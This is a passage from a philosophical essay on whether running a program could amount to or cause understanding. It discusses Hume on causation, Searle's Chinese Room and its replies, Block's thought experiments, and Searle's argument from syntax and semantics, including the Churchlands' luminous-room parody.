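Some scholars think that Hume believed in hidden natures himself. On their reading, a cause has some property from which its effect could be inferred a priori, but human beings can't grasp that property. Millican disagrees, because such a property would make it impossible for the cause to occur without its effect, and Hume keeps insisting that people can conceive of the one without the other. The dispute has gone on since the 1980s. Millican (2024), in *Hume as Regularity Theorist*, defends the older view that Hume reduced causation to regularity. Clarke gains nothing whichever side is right, just as he gains nothing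 from the hidden connexions that Locke suggested. Buckle (2007), in *Hume's Sceptical Materialism*, takes Hume's scepticism to be a denial that people know the essences of things. He quotes Hume's remark that he couldn't approve of attempts to penetrate into the nature of bodies until he saw them succeed "in some one instance at least".

Even though people write programs and so know their natures completely, they may not know all the powers of the machines that run them. A program needs a physical system to run it, and nobody can work out from the program's rules everything else that the system does. A brass adding machine, for example, gets warm as it works, though none of its seven rules is about heat. A critic may reply that any understanding would then come from the brass and not from the program. Perhaps it would, but a critic who says this gives up the claim that no computer could understand.

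### Must an explanation allow a derivation?

Everyone in the debate about water agrees that it took experiments to discover what happens when water boils. They disagree about whether someone who knew every fact about the molecules could then tell by reasoning alone that the water was boiling. An explanation is reductive if it accounts for a higher-level fact, such as boiling, entirely in lower-level terms. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, hold that a reductive explanation must allow this kind of derivation. Block and Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, hold that it need not. Polger, in *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction*, explains that the answer matters because some arguments against physicalism, the view that everything is physical, rely on a contrast with cases like water. If even the facts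 about water don't follow from physics by reasoning alone, then it's no special problem for physicalism that facts about minds don't.

Chalmers and Jackson give the reasoner four kinds of information:

- P is every truth of microphysics, including the laws.
- Q is every truth about conscious experience. They add it because deciding whether something is red or hot may depend on how it looks or feels.
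- T is the statement that the world contains nothing more than the rest of the information requires. Without it, the reasoner couldn't rule out angels.
- I tells her who she is and what time it is, like a "you are here" marker on a map. Without it she couldn't tell whether her own lakes held H2O or whether she lived on a distant twin planet, where a liquid called XYZ looks the same.

Chalmers and Jackson argue that, for any ordinary truth M about things such as water or living creatures, a perfect reasoner could know a priori that if PQTI is true, then M is true. They don't think she needs a definition of "water" in terms of particles. They support this with a famous example about knowledge. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. In fact Jones doesn't own a Ford, but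 Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Readers can tell from these facts alone that Smith's belief is true and that he doesn't know it to be true. They can do so without a definition of "knowledge", which philosophers still hadn't agreed on when Chalmers and Jackson wrote, after four decades of trying.

The reasoner deals with water in much the same way. She works out from the particles how large bodies of matter move, what they consist of and how they look. Then she applies the concept of water, as readers of the story apply the concept of knowledge. No human could take in so much information, so Chalmers and Jackson imagine giving someone a supercomputer to do the physics and a virtual reality device to supply the experiences.

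In a passage that Chalmers and Jackson quote, Block and Stalnaker describe a woman who doesn't know how water boils, or perhaps even that it consists of molecules. Someone gives her a complete theory of physics and a microphysical description of water boiling. They say she can't deduce that water is boiling, because for all she knows she is on the twin planet. She would have to learn from experience that the theory is true of the stuff around her. Chalmers and Jackson answer that she lacks only the information about where she is (I), which they had already said she would need.

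Block and Stalnaker also object to definitions such as "the waterish stuff around here", because more than one kind of stuff might fit. Chalmers and Jackson agree that the definitions fail. But they say that if the lakes turned out to hold two such liquids in roughly equal amounts, people would conclude that there were two sorts of water. A reader who agrees has applied the concept of water to an imagined case without doing any chemistry.

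The reply about location is convincing, but it's less clear that the reasoner brings nothing else with her. *Blocking the A Priori Passage* argues that she also needs principles that connect particles with water, and that Chalmers and Jackson can't account for these without making their thesis trivial. Someone who uses the word "water" competently has usually spent years around water. Some of what she learned in that time is part of having the concept and some is evidence about the world, and nobody has a reliable way to tell which is which.

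Chalmers and Jackson limit their thesis to natural phenomena outside psychology, so this may not apply to understanding. They say in a note that they think PQTI also implies the truths about what people believe, but they don't defend this claim there.

Suppose, though, that understanding does work like water and that Chalmers and Jackson are right about water. Then a computational explanation of understanding succeeds only if a perfect reasoner could derive the understanding. Proving that she couldn't is probably a critic's best hope of refuting the explanation a priori. But the proof would have to show more than that a program's description doesn't imply understanding. Chalmers and Jackson accept that nobody can know a priori that a glass of H2O is a glass of water. The reasoner also needs to know how H2O behaves, how it looks and where it turns up. To recognise understanding in a machine,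 she might similarly need to know what goes on in people who understand and what it enables them to do. A critic who considers only the program's rules leaves this out, and the derivation fails for water too without information of this kind.

If Block and Stalnaker are right, the critic is worse off, because even a proof that nobody could derive understanding from any amount of information about a computation wouldn't refute the explanation. People can explain boiling without such a derivation. Computationalists would still need a reason to believe their own view. They might argue that identifying understanding with a computation explains more than treating them as two things that happen to go together, as with water and H2O. They would need empirical evidence to make that case, as they would on Chalmers and Jackson's view, where the conditional about PQTI is a priori only because its "if"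 clause contains all the empirical information.

### What computationalists can't take from Hume

Hume's principle applies equally to anyone who claims to prove that computation does cause understanding. An engineer might say that her program goes through the same steps as a fluent speaker's brain, so understanding must result. If she means that the steps cause some further state, she is predicting an effect, and Hume would ask what she has observed. Near the end of his section on the soul, Hume says that nobody has grounds for an a priori conclusion about the operations of any object, whether spirit or matter.

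Hume's principle doesn't directly support computationalism either. Even if anything might cause anything, as far as reason can tell, nothing follows about what understanding consists in. Computationalism is the view that understanding consists in running the right program. If running the program caused understanding, the two would be distinct, and computationalism would be false.

Constant conjunction alone wouldn't show whether running a program causes understanding or is what understanding consists in. If every system that ran a certain program turned out to understand Chinese, and nothing else did, that would fit both views equally well. Experimenters might make some progress by trying to run the program without producing the understanding. They can often stop a cause from having its effect, for instance by wetting a match so that striking it produces no flame, but they can't separate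 a thing from what it consists in. If no one ever managed to run the program without producing understanding, that would be some evidence for computationalism, though it might only mean that they hadn't found the right way to interfere.

### Two questions for any impossibility argument

Whether Hume's reply applies to an argument that computers can't have understanding depends on whether the argument's key premise is causal or constitutive, and on how anyone is supposed to know that premise. The wording may not show which kind of premise it is. "Bring about" usually introduces a causal claim and "amount to" a constitutive one, but "give rise to" and "yield" can introduce either.

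The premise that rules for rearranging marks can't give rise to meaning can be read as a causal claim. If someone defends that claim by saying it's obvious from what rules and marks are, she is in Clarke's position and Hume's reply applies in full. If she argues instead that people have built many machines and none has meant anything, Hume would not object to her method, but a future machine could still mean something.

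If she means that following such rules isn't what meaning something consists in, Hume's reply doesn't answer her claim, and she may be right. But she needs to show that her case is like the tablet and not like water. Everyone knows what being taller consists in, and no discovery could show that it consists in swallowing a tablet. People used the word "water" for centuries without knowing what water consists in, so they had no grounds then for ruling out hydrogen. The difficulty of her task depends on which kind of understanding she means. If it is the ability to use words correctly and explain them, people already have a fair idea of what it consists in, and they can test a running program for it by asking it to explain something. If it is having thoughts that are about things, philosophers still disagree about what that consists in, so she would need an account of aboutness before she could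 be sure that no program has such thoughts.

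## The Chinese Room and other thought experiments

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People who hear this story will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention whether he did. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained "scripts", which were information about what usually happens in places like restaurants.

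Searle set out to refute what he called "strong AI", the view that such a machine literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand it. He had no objection to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

### A man and two sets of stories

Searle imagines doing the machine's work himself, rather than just looking around inside it like the visitor to Leibniz's mill. He is locked in a room, knows no Chinese and doubts that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese symbols, along with rules in English for matching symbols in one batch to symbols in another purely by shape, and for choosing which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and some questions, the symbols he returns "answers", and the English rules "the program". In time he follows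 the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

The same people also give him stories and questions in English, as a control. His answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands the English stories, whereas he answers the Chinese questions only by matching shapes. Searle thinks it quite obvious that the man doesn't understand a word of the Chinese stories.

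The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hauser's objection that the man might understand Chinese without being aware of it. But the judgement that he doesn't understand it depends on more than how things seem to him. If someone asked him in English which symbol means "hamburger", he wouldn't know. He can produce the right symbols but can't explain any of them, his thoughts about them aren't about restaurants, and he has no experience of following a story.

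Searle extends his conclusion from the man to every computer by adding that a computer running the program has nothing the man lacks, and that the man could follow any other program just as well as Schank's. One imagined case can support such a broad conclusion. If running a program were sufficient for understanding Chinese, every system that ran it would understand Chinese, so a single system that ran it without understanding would refute the claim. The dispute is about whether Searle has found such a system.

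Searle is more cautious about how people understand. He says nobody has given any reason to think they run a program when they understand English, but he acknowledges that he hasn't shown they don't.

### Who is supposed to understand?

According to the systems reply, Searle should have asked whether the whole system understands Chinese, not whether the man does. The man works with a ledger of rules, scratch paper and a stock of symbols, and he does only the job of a computer's central processor. Someone who thinks that running the program produces understanding can attribute that understanding to the whole system. The man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't entail that the system fails to, just as a bus can carry forty passengers even though its engine can't. Copeland, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the inference from part to whole a fallacy. Collins had rejected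 a similar inference by Clarke, from the particles of a brain to the brain. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, also grants that the conclusion about the system doesn't follow, but he thinks Searle's opponents still have to explain how a system could understand Chinese when the part that manipulates the symbols doesn't.

Searle replies by imagining that the man memorises the ledger and the symbols and does all the calculations in his head. He can even work outdoors. He still won't understand Chinese, and Searle concludes that the system can't either, because it is now just a part of him.

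Searle first argued from a part, the man, to the whole room. When he supposes that the man has memorised the system, he argues from the man to a part of him. This inference is also invalid, because parts of people can do things that the people themselves can't. In Copeland's example, modules in the brain solve tensor equations when someone catches a cricket ball, though most cricketers couldn't solve one themselves.

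Cole and Block have both compared the man who memorises the rules to someone with multiple personalities. Cole complains that Searle gives far too little detail about the conversation. If the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't be about Searle's height or breakfast, because his memories play no part in producing them. The same program might also answer questions in Korean, and those answers might reflect different memories and include a denial of knowing any Chinese. Cole argues that if anyone understands these questions, it isn't Searle, so Searle's ignorance doesn't show that nobody does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the virtual mind reply. Its defenders need only claim that running the program might create a mind that understands Chinese, not that a man and some paper understand it. Roger Penrose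 finds it very implausible that such understanding could exist without affecting the consciousness of the person carrying out the steps.

Searle is similarly incredulous about the systems reply. He also says that the supposed Chinese subsystem is nothing like the English one, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But this describes what the man knows about Chinese, and Searle's opponents argue that the subsystem may know more than the man does.

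Searle has a better argument, which is that his opponents credit the system with understanding only because it gives the right answers by means of a program, and he designed the example to cast doubt on that reason. If having inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough, he says, the stomach would understand things too, since at some level of description it processes information. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that the system must understand. But his opponents' lack of proof doesn't establish Searle's own claim that running the program can't be sufficient for understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shaffer thinks that familiar versions of the systems reply beg the question, but that a version about possibility succeeds, because in some possible worlds understanding emerges from complex symbol manipulation.

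Much the same exchange occurs in a Soviet short story from nineteen years earlier. In Dneprov's *The Game* (1961), 1,400 young mathematicians at a congress spend four hours in a stadium adding binary numbers and passing on the results. The next day Professor Zarubin tells them that they were acting as the parts of a computer, and that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knows. He concludes that machines can't think. A delegate called Golovin objects that nobody ever said a single neuron has thoughts, since a thought is the joint product of many neurons. Zarubin asks whether the air was full of "machine superthoughts", and Golovin sits down without answering.

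Golovin gave up too soon, because Zarubin had made Golovin's view sound silly without answering it. Translating one short sentence also takes little understanding, so one could agree that this stadium understood nothing and still think a better program would produce understanding.

Cole's own thought experiment is closer to Golovin's side. He imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and fully aware of the chemical signals it receives and sends. These neurons would find it implausible that together they produced someone who understands English, and they would be wrong, because Cole understands English. Real neurons presumably aren't conscious, so this isn't an observed case of components making such a mistake. But it illustrates why the man in the room would report the same ignorance of Chinese whether or not the system he was running understood it, so his report isn't evidence either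 way.

### Adding a body or copying a brain

Defenders of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room doesn't know what a hamburger is. Most people know because they have seen or eaten one. Perhaps a computer could learn in a similar way if it controlled a robot with a camera and arms. Searle responds that if the robot understands because of its causal relations with the world, then understanding isn't just a matter of manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself in the robot's head. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he returns move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this, so to him they are just more symbols.

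In 1980 Fodor replied that Searle was right about programs but wrong about robots. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought Searle had shown only that a man in the head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, and had wrongly inferred that no link would work. The weakness in Fodor's reply was that nobody knew what the right links were. It's also still doubtful that asking the man would settle whether the robot understands. If someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, the reply might describe an old friend, while Searle, asked over the phone, would describe the room he is in. Even if the robot reply succeeds, it counts only against the strongest claim, that no computer could ever understand.

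Other critics propose a different program, one that simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she answers questions about a story. If she understands, it seems that the computer should too. Searle responds by replacing the computer with water pipes whose connections correspond to the synapses in her brain. The man looks up which valves to open and close, and the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He thinks the simulation copies the pattern of firings but leaves out the brain's power to cause intentional states, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched.

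The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in the water-pipe example, Searle no longer relies only on the man's ignorance of Chinese. The man only works the valves, so readers must judge whether the waterworks understands Chinese, and they have little to go on except the feeling that plumbing doesn't understand things. Ray Kurzweil argues that the same reasoning would show that brains can't understand, since concentrations of neurotransmitters are meaningless in themselves.

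Searle's comparison with a simulated rainstorm is also doubtful. Simulated rain isn't wet, but a simulated adding machine does produce sums, and Searle says that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities", though no intentionality. He compares intentionality with lactation and photosynthesis, and simulating lactation produces no milk. If understanding is more like calculating, a simulation might be enough. The water-pipe example doesn't show whether understanding is more like calculating or more like lactation.

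### Good behaviour and Block's table

People judge whether others understand Chinese by how they behave. According to the other minds reply, a computer that behaves equally well should also be judged to understand it. Searle answers that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He says it can't be just computation and its output, because these can exist without understanding. This answer assumes what the Chinese room was supposed to show, so it works only if the rest of his argument does.

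Searle agrees that we would find it irresistible to attribute intentionality to a robot that behaved just like a person, but says we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. Critics ask what he attributes to people beyond such behaviour, and how he could tell whether a visitor from another planet had it. Asking the system itself doesn't help. In 2024, ChatGPT produced a statement that it understood English words and, minutes later, a statement that it didn't truly understand meaning, according to output printed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

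Searle has a stronger case when he denies that understanding consists in behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block supports this denial in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, where he argues against the view that intelligence, meaning the possession of thought or reason, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. It does the same for each later sentence, matching the whole conversation so far. The machine always replies sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

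The one-hour limit allows a rough estimate of the list's size. At 50 words a minute, an hour's typing comes to 3,000 words. Suppose the interrogator types half of them. If she had only ten words to choose from at each point, she could still produce 10¹⁵⁰⁰ different sequences, and the machine needs a reply ready for each. But Block wants it to cope with anything she types, including gibberish. If each of her 1,500 words has five letters and a space, she presses 9,000 keys. With 27 keys, there are 27⁹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹²⁹⁰⁰, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

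Nobody could build this machine, but the argument still works because Block is attacking a claim about what intelligence consists in, and an impractical example can refute that kind of claim. However, because the list would have to be so large, no real machine that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever comes up can be using one. Such a machine's conversation may therefore be good evidence that it understands, though understanding doesn't consist in conversing well.

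The list doesn't help Searle against computationalists, either. Block compares his machine to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who saw only the boards would think Jones was a genius, and would change her mind on learning how he chose his moves. Computationalists can accept this, because they too think intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers. Block says his machine lacks the "richness" of information processing that intelligence requires, and admits he can't say much about what that richness is. He doesn't claim that no program could have it.

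### Crowds, speed and one neuron at a time

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block describes a system with a much better process. He imagines a table that lists, for each of your mental states and each input from your senses, what you would do and which state you would go into next. Each of a billion people in China has a two-way radio and is responsible for one entry. Satellites display the current state to everyone, and a citizen acts only when the state and the input match her entry. Together they control an artificial body for an hour, and it responds to everything as you would. In other versions, each person does the job of a single neuron.

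Block sees reason to doubt that this system has any mental states, especially experiences. He adds that its screams and winces aren't good evidence of pain, because somebody designed it to mimic ours. His main concern is experience, so a reader could agree that the nation feels no pain and still wonder whether it understands English.

Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, discusses an objection by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who calculated that a billion people would be far too few. The number of people needed for an adequate table would be at least a 1 followed by 30 million zeros, because the table has a separate entry for each combination of signals, and a hundred million on-off signals can combine in about that many ways. Nobody can picture a crowd that large, so it's unclear what people are judging when they picture China. The version with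 neurons needs only about 86 billion people, roughly ten times the world's population. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* grants that even this is unrealistic, because there aren't enough people and they would be too slow and get bored, but defends the example as intelligible. It reports that many people have a strong intuition that the system has no mental states like ours. If people react the same way to systems that differ so much in size, they probably aren't responding to the details of either.

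Speed makes it just as hard to imagine the Chinese Room correctly. Suppose a program takes a trillion elementary steps to produce one word. A man doing one step a second would need more than 30,000 years to produce that word. Readers who imagine him leafing through a rule book and handing out a slip after a few minutes are imagining a much simpler program.

Daniel Dennett thinks slowness matters in itself, because a creature that can't keep up with its surroundings isn't intelligent in practice. Tim Maudlin disagrees, and so does Block, who imagines beings so slow that people can follow their conversations only in time-lapse films. It would be strange to conclude that these beings don't understand each other. But slowness can mislead observers. The Churchlands describe someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves.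 He is wrong, because the waves he makes oscillate too slowly to be visible. So the slowness of Searle's room doesn't show that nothing in it understands, but it is a reason to distrust the feeling that nothing does.

Other thought experiments start with a person and change her gradually, and they tend to produce the opposite reaction. Suppose surgeons replace your brain cells one by one with chips that respond to inputs just as the old cells did. According to Pylyshyn, if Searle were right, you would probably keep speaking exactly as you do now but eventually stop meaning anything by it.

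The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a variation in which Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons, and Searle operates each artificial replacement by radio from the Chinese Room. When a signal reaches an artificial neuron, a light comes on, and Searle follows his rules to work switches that make the neuron release its chemicals. Neither man knows about the arrangement, and Otto behaves just as before. If Otto stops understanding what people tell him at some point, it's hard to say when or why.

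Chalmers uses gradual replacement to argue about consciousness. If a person's experiences faded as the chips went in, she would still sincerely describe them as vivid, and Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about her own experience. This argument is weaker for understanding, because people are often wrong about whether they understand something. But those people usually make mistakes that show they don't understand, and Otto would still explain words, correct himself and follow jokes as well as before.

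Searle says it's an empirical question whether materials other than neurons could produce intentionality. So he could allow that a person with chips in her head still understands, because the chips happen to have the right causal powers, and still deny that the program they run is enough for understanding. It's harder for him to say this about Otto, because Searle and his switches share mainly the pattern of signals with a neuron.

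Block also describes a case in which people's matter is gradually replaced. Tiny creatures fly spaceships the size of electrons and protons, steering them to mimic real particles. Colonists arrive in that part of the universe, eat food and breathe air made of these ships, and after a few years consist mainly of them. Block thinks the colonists would feel and think as before. If he is right, a system can think even though it depends on the work of creatures inside it who don't share its thoughts.

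### What such judgements are evidence of

According to Paul Thagard, every thought experiment in philosophy has an equal and opposite one. The cases above come close to supporting his claim. Many people judge that pipes arranged like a brain don't understand anything, and that a brain still understands as chips replace its cells, even if the pipes and the chips run the same program. Both judgements could be right if the material matters, but one is wrong if the program is what matters. The judgements alone don't show whether understanding depends on the program or the material.

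If running a program is supposed to cause understanding, Hume would ask what anyone has observed. Nobody has watched a nation run a brain's program or seen pipes with as many connections as a brain. People have long experience of clerks, crowds and ordinary plumbing, and they expect these unfamiliar systems to be like them. This expectation has some value, since we often judge new things correctly by their likeness to familiar ones. But it becomes less reliable as the likeness fades, and a waterworks that can discuss hamburgers is not much like ordinary plumbing. The more favourable judgement about Otto has the same weakness, because it comes from experience of people who talk sensibly and have ordinary neurons.

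People can check this sort of expectation only for brains, where it turns out to be wrong. Block admits that no physical mechanism seems a likely seat of experience, "least of all a brain". Steven Pinker mentions a science fiction story in which aliens can't believe that humans think, because human heads are full of meat. People disregard this feeling about brains because they know that they have both brains and experiences. Block accepts that his argument is therefore partly empirical. He thinks the doubt about the Chinese nation stands because we have no similar knowledge that would justify disregarding it.

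Block's principle is that we shouldn't accept a doctrine with an absurd consequence if we have no good reason to believe either one and can't explain the absurdity away. This is a sensible reason not to believe that the nation has a mind, though Block says his argument is vulnerable if someone does explain the absurdity away. But Searle wants to show that running a program can never be sufficient for understanding, whatever anyone finds out later, and a feeling about an unfamiliar system can't show that.

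Intuitions can be better evidence when the question is what understanding consists in. The story about Smith and the Ford gave readers every fact they needed, and Block's list of conversations is similar. He says exactly how the machine works, and readers can see that it never works out a reply for itself. But he doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence alone. On one theory about what the word "intelligence" refers to, he would have to admit that the machine is intelligent if people turned out to process information in the same way. If he accepts that theory, denying that the machine is intelligent commits him to the empirical claim that people don't work like that, and he thinks psychologists have good evidence for it.

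Searle doesn't say how his program works, because it is supposed to stand for every program, so readers can't examine the process to judge whether it amounts to understanding. They can consider the man in the room, and they are very probably right that he doesn't understand Chinese, but only Searle's defenders would take that to show that the room doesn't understand it either.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the AI researchers Simon and Eisenstadt think Searle refutes the claim that any program able to pass the Turing test must understand, but not the claim that someone could program a computer to meet the ordinary criteria for understanding. In 2001 Robert Damper could still dismiss the Chinese Room because a program that conversed so well was science fiction. Programs can now converse on almost any subject, so people can study how one works to find out whether it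 understands, instead of relying on a thought experiment.

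## Searle's deduction that programs are not sufficient for minds

Searle came to treat the Chinese Room as an illustration of a simpler argument. In *Can Computers Think?* (1984), he calls it a parable that reminds people of "a fact that we knew all along", which is that understanding a language takes more than having some symbols. Anyone who already knows this should be able to reason from it directly, without first deciding whether the man, the room or nobody understands Chinese. The version that Searle published in 1990 begins with three axioms and a conclusion:

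- Axiom 1: A computer program is purely formal, so all it has is syntax.
- Axiom 2: People's minds have contents, so they have semantics.
- Axiom 3: Syntax alone is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics.
- Conclusion 1: So a program alone is neither constitutive of a mind nor sufficient for one.

He then adds a premise about brains and draws three more conclusions:

- Axiom 4: Brains cause minds.
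- Conclusion 2: Anything else that caused minds would need causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains.
- Conclusion 3: An artificial brain would have to duplicate those powers, and it couldn't do so just by running a program.
- Conclusion 4: Brains themselves don't produce minds just by running a program.

Searle attacks only strong AI, which implies that anything running the right program must be thinking. He isn't trying to prove that no computer can think. He even says that brains are computers in a trivial sense, because a computer can simulate them at some level.

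In 1984 he also explained how he knows each premise. He considers programs formal by definition, and he thinks it is an obvious fact that people's thoughts are about things, such as Kansas City or a cold beer. He calls the premise about syntax a "conceptual truth" and, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a "simple logical truth". Only "brains cause minds" is, for him, "just a fact about how the world works", and conclusion 1 doesn't depend on it. So Searle thinks he can refute strong AI without examining any machine, and that the refutation will hold whatever engineers build later.

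His first axiom fits the adding machine better than it fits a neural network, which has no list of rules for symbols. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, describe networks whose connection strengths turn one pattern of activity into another, and deny that Searle's argument applies to them. Searle replies that a machine working one step at a time can compute anything a parallel network can. He also imagines a gym full of English speakers who do the work of the network's units, and says that neither the individuals nor the group would understand Chinese.

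Churchland and Churchland answer that no neuron in a brain understands English either. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with over 10³ connections each, so a gym with a person for every neuron and a child to run along every connection would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the population of 10,000 earths. The Churchlands would expect such a gym to think, though slowly. They don't claim to know that it would, but they see no "a priori guarantee that it could not be thinking". Still, each unit in a network responds to its inputs without regard to what they mean, so Searle's axiom does cover networks in a broad sense of "formal", and his premise about syntax is more doubtful.

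### What "sufficient" means

The Churchlands complain that the premise about syntax already carries 90 per cent of the weight of a conclusion almost identical to it. Like Clarke's "arise from, or be compounded of", the premise also joins two claims, that syntax is not constitutive of meaning and that it is not sufficient for meaning. The first is about what meaning consists in. The second may be about that too, or about whether manipulating symbols is enough to produce meaning.

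If Searle's premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics means that running a program cannot produce meaning, it's hard to see how anyone could know this without testing it. Searle appeals to the distinction between form and content, but two distinct things can still be cause and effect. Pressing a doorbell is distinct from the chime in the hall, and nobody could discover the chime by analysing the word "pressing". In a house with the right wiring, pressing the button is enough to produce the chime, and visitors find out whether the wiring is right by pressing it.

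Perhaps Searle means something stronger by "sufficient", a logical guarantee that holds whatever the wiring. That makes his premise very plausible, but a similar premise about brains is just as plausible. Nobody could tell from the concept of a neuron's firing that enough firings would produce a thought about Kansas City, yet Searle holds that brains cause such thoughts. If firings can cause thoughts without logically guaranteeing them, then logic alone doesn't rule out that running a program can too.

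The constitutive reading is a greater threat to computationalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes Searle's 1980 remark that running a program "could not be constitutive of intentionality", because someone could run it and still lack the right kind of intentionality. If he's right, computationalism is false, but running a program might still cause understanding. Searle comes close to admitting this in 1990. His computers give off heat and a humming noise, and he finds no "logically compelling reason" why they couldn't also give off consciousness. He calls the idea scientifically "out of the question", and adds that believers in strong AI wouldn't want it, since the consciousness would come from the hardware. He is probably right about what they want, but whether the idea is scientifically out of the question depends on evidence, and he doesn't offer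 any there.

It's also doubtful that the constitutive claim is true by definition. "Syntax" and "semantics" mean different things, but so did "water" and "H2O", yet water is H2O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "essentialist objection" that Wakefield defends, following Block. On this view, a computational account of meaning is a scientific theory rather than an analysis of the ordinary concept, so we should judge it by how much it explains, even if it conflicts with what seemed obvious.

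Searle argues for his logical truth by saying that anyone who tries to imagine its opposite runs into inconsistencies. Suppose some undetected Chinese thinking is going on in the room. The man gets bored and decides to treat the symbols as chess moves, while a woman looking in through the window reads them as stock-market predictions. Searle asks which meaning the system is now "giving off". He concludes that formal symbols have no meaning of their own, since people can interpret them in unlimited ways.

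The adding machine supports Searle up to a point, since nothing on its tape favours one convention for reading the strokes over another. But an observer's freedom to read them differently doesn't show that no reading is right. A scientist could assign a chess move to every pattern of firing in Searle's brain, and Searle would still be thinking about Kansas City. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a photograph of Turing, which is about Turing even if someone mistakes it for a picture of someone else.

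Some philosophers think that causal connections give thoughts their contents too. According to externalists, a state is about kiwis if it has the right causal connection to kiwis. Internalists think its content depends instead on its causal connections to other states in the same system, such as those for "bird" and "flightless". Neither kind of connection requires anyone to interpret the states, and a computer's states could have both.

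Searle rejects externalist theories of meaning. If a robot picks up a hamburger and this triggers a symbol in its head, he says, the connection is irrelevant unless some mind represents it. He may be right, but this is a substantial claim about what makes a symbol about something, and it doesn't follow from the meaning of "syntax". If the externalists are right, Searle's premise that syntax isn't enough for meaning is still true, because meaning also depends on things outside the program. But a computer with a camera could then have thoughts about kiwis, and the premise would count only against computationalists who think the outside world contributes nothing. Internalist theories are a bigger problem for him, because they base meaning on connections between states, which are just what a program specifies. To defend his premise, he would have to show that those theories are wrong, and he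 can't do that by calling the premise a logical truth.

### A magnet in a dark room

The Churchlands agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and they allow that his premise about syntax may be true. They deny that he knows it. To show why, they construct a parallel argument about light. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic at the time might have replied:

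- Axiom 1: Electricity is a force, and so is magnetism.
- Axiom 2: What is essential to light is its luminance.
- Axiom 3: Forces alone are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for luminance.
- Conclusion 1: So light doesn't consist in electricity and magnetism, and they aren't sufficient for it.

The critic supports the third axiom with the example of a man pumping a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory, the moving magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should be luminous. But the room is pitch-black, and the critic declares it inconceivable that anyone could make light just by moving forces around.

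The man is far too slow, and it's easy to work out by how much. Suppose he manages two strokes a second. Visible light oscillates about 5 × 10¹⁴ times a second, which is faster by a factor of

(5 × 10¹⁴) ÷ 2 = 2.5 × 10¹⁴.

He would have to pump for about eight million years to match the number of oscillations visible light completes in one second. Wavelength is the speed of light, 3 × 10⁸ metres a second, divided by the frequency. This gives 6 × 10⁻⁷ metres for visible light, less than a thousandth of a millimetre, and 1.5 × 10⁸ metres for the man's waves, nearly twelve times the width of the earth. Human eyes don't respond to waves that long, and his are also extremely weak.

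The critic might answer that frequency is irrelevant, since the room already contains everything essential to light according to Maxwell's theory. Maxwell could insist that the room is full of light too feeble to see, but people in the 1860s would have laughed at him. The Churchlands think he could only deny the third axiom, dismiss the dark room as irrelevant to the nature of light, and ask for more research into whether electromagnetic waves behave exactly as light does. They recommend replying to Searle in the same way.

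They also mention people who really did reason like the critic. George Berkeley found it unintelligible that compression waves in the air could constitute sound, and William Blake and Goethe found it inconceivable that small particles could constitute light. Even in the twentieth century, some people couldn't imagine that inanimate matter, however organised, could be sufficient for life.

These cases show that a premise like Searle's can seem obvious and still be false, but they don't show that such premises are usually false. For example, sceptics were right that alchemists couldn't turn lead into gold by heating it and mixing it with other things, though they couldn't have proved this from the meanings of "lead" and "mixing". Maxwell had evidence that light is an electromagnetic wave, because the speed he calculated for such waves was close to the measured speed of light. Computationalists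 need evidence for their view too, and the luminous room doesn't provide any.

### Recipes and cakes

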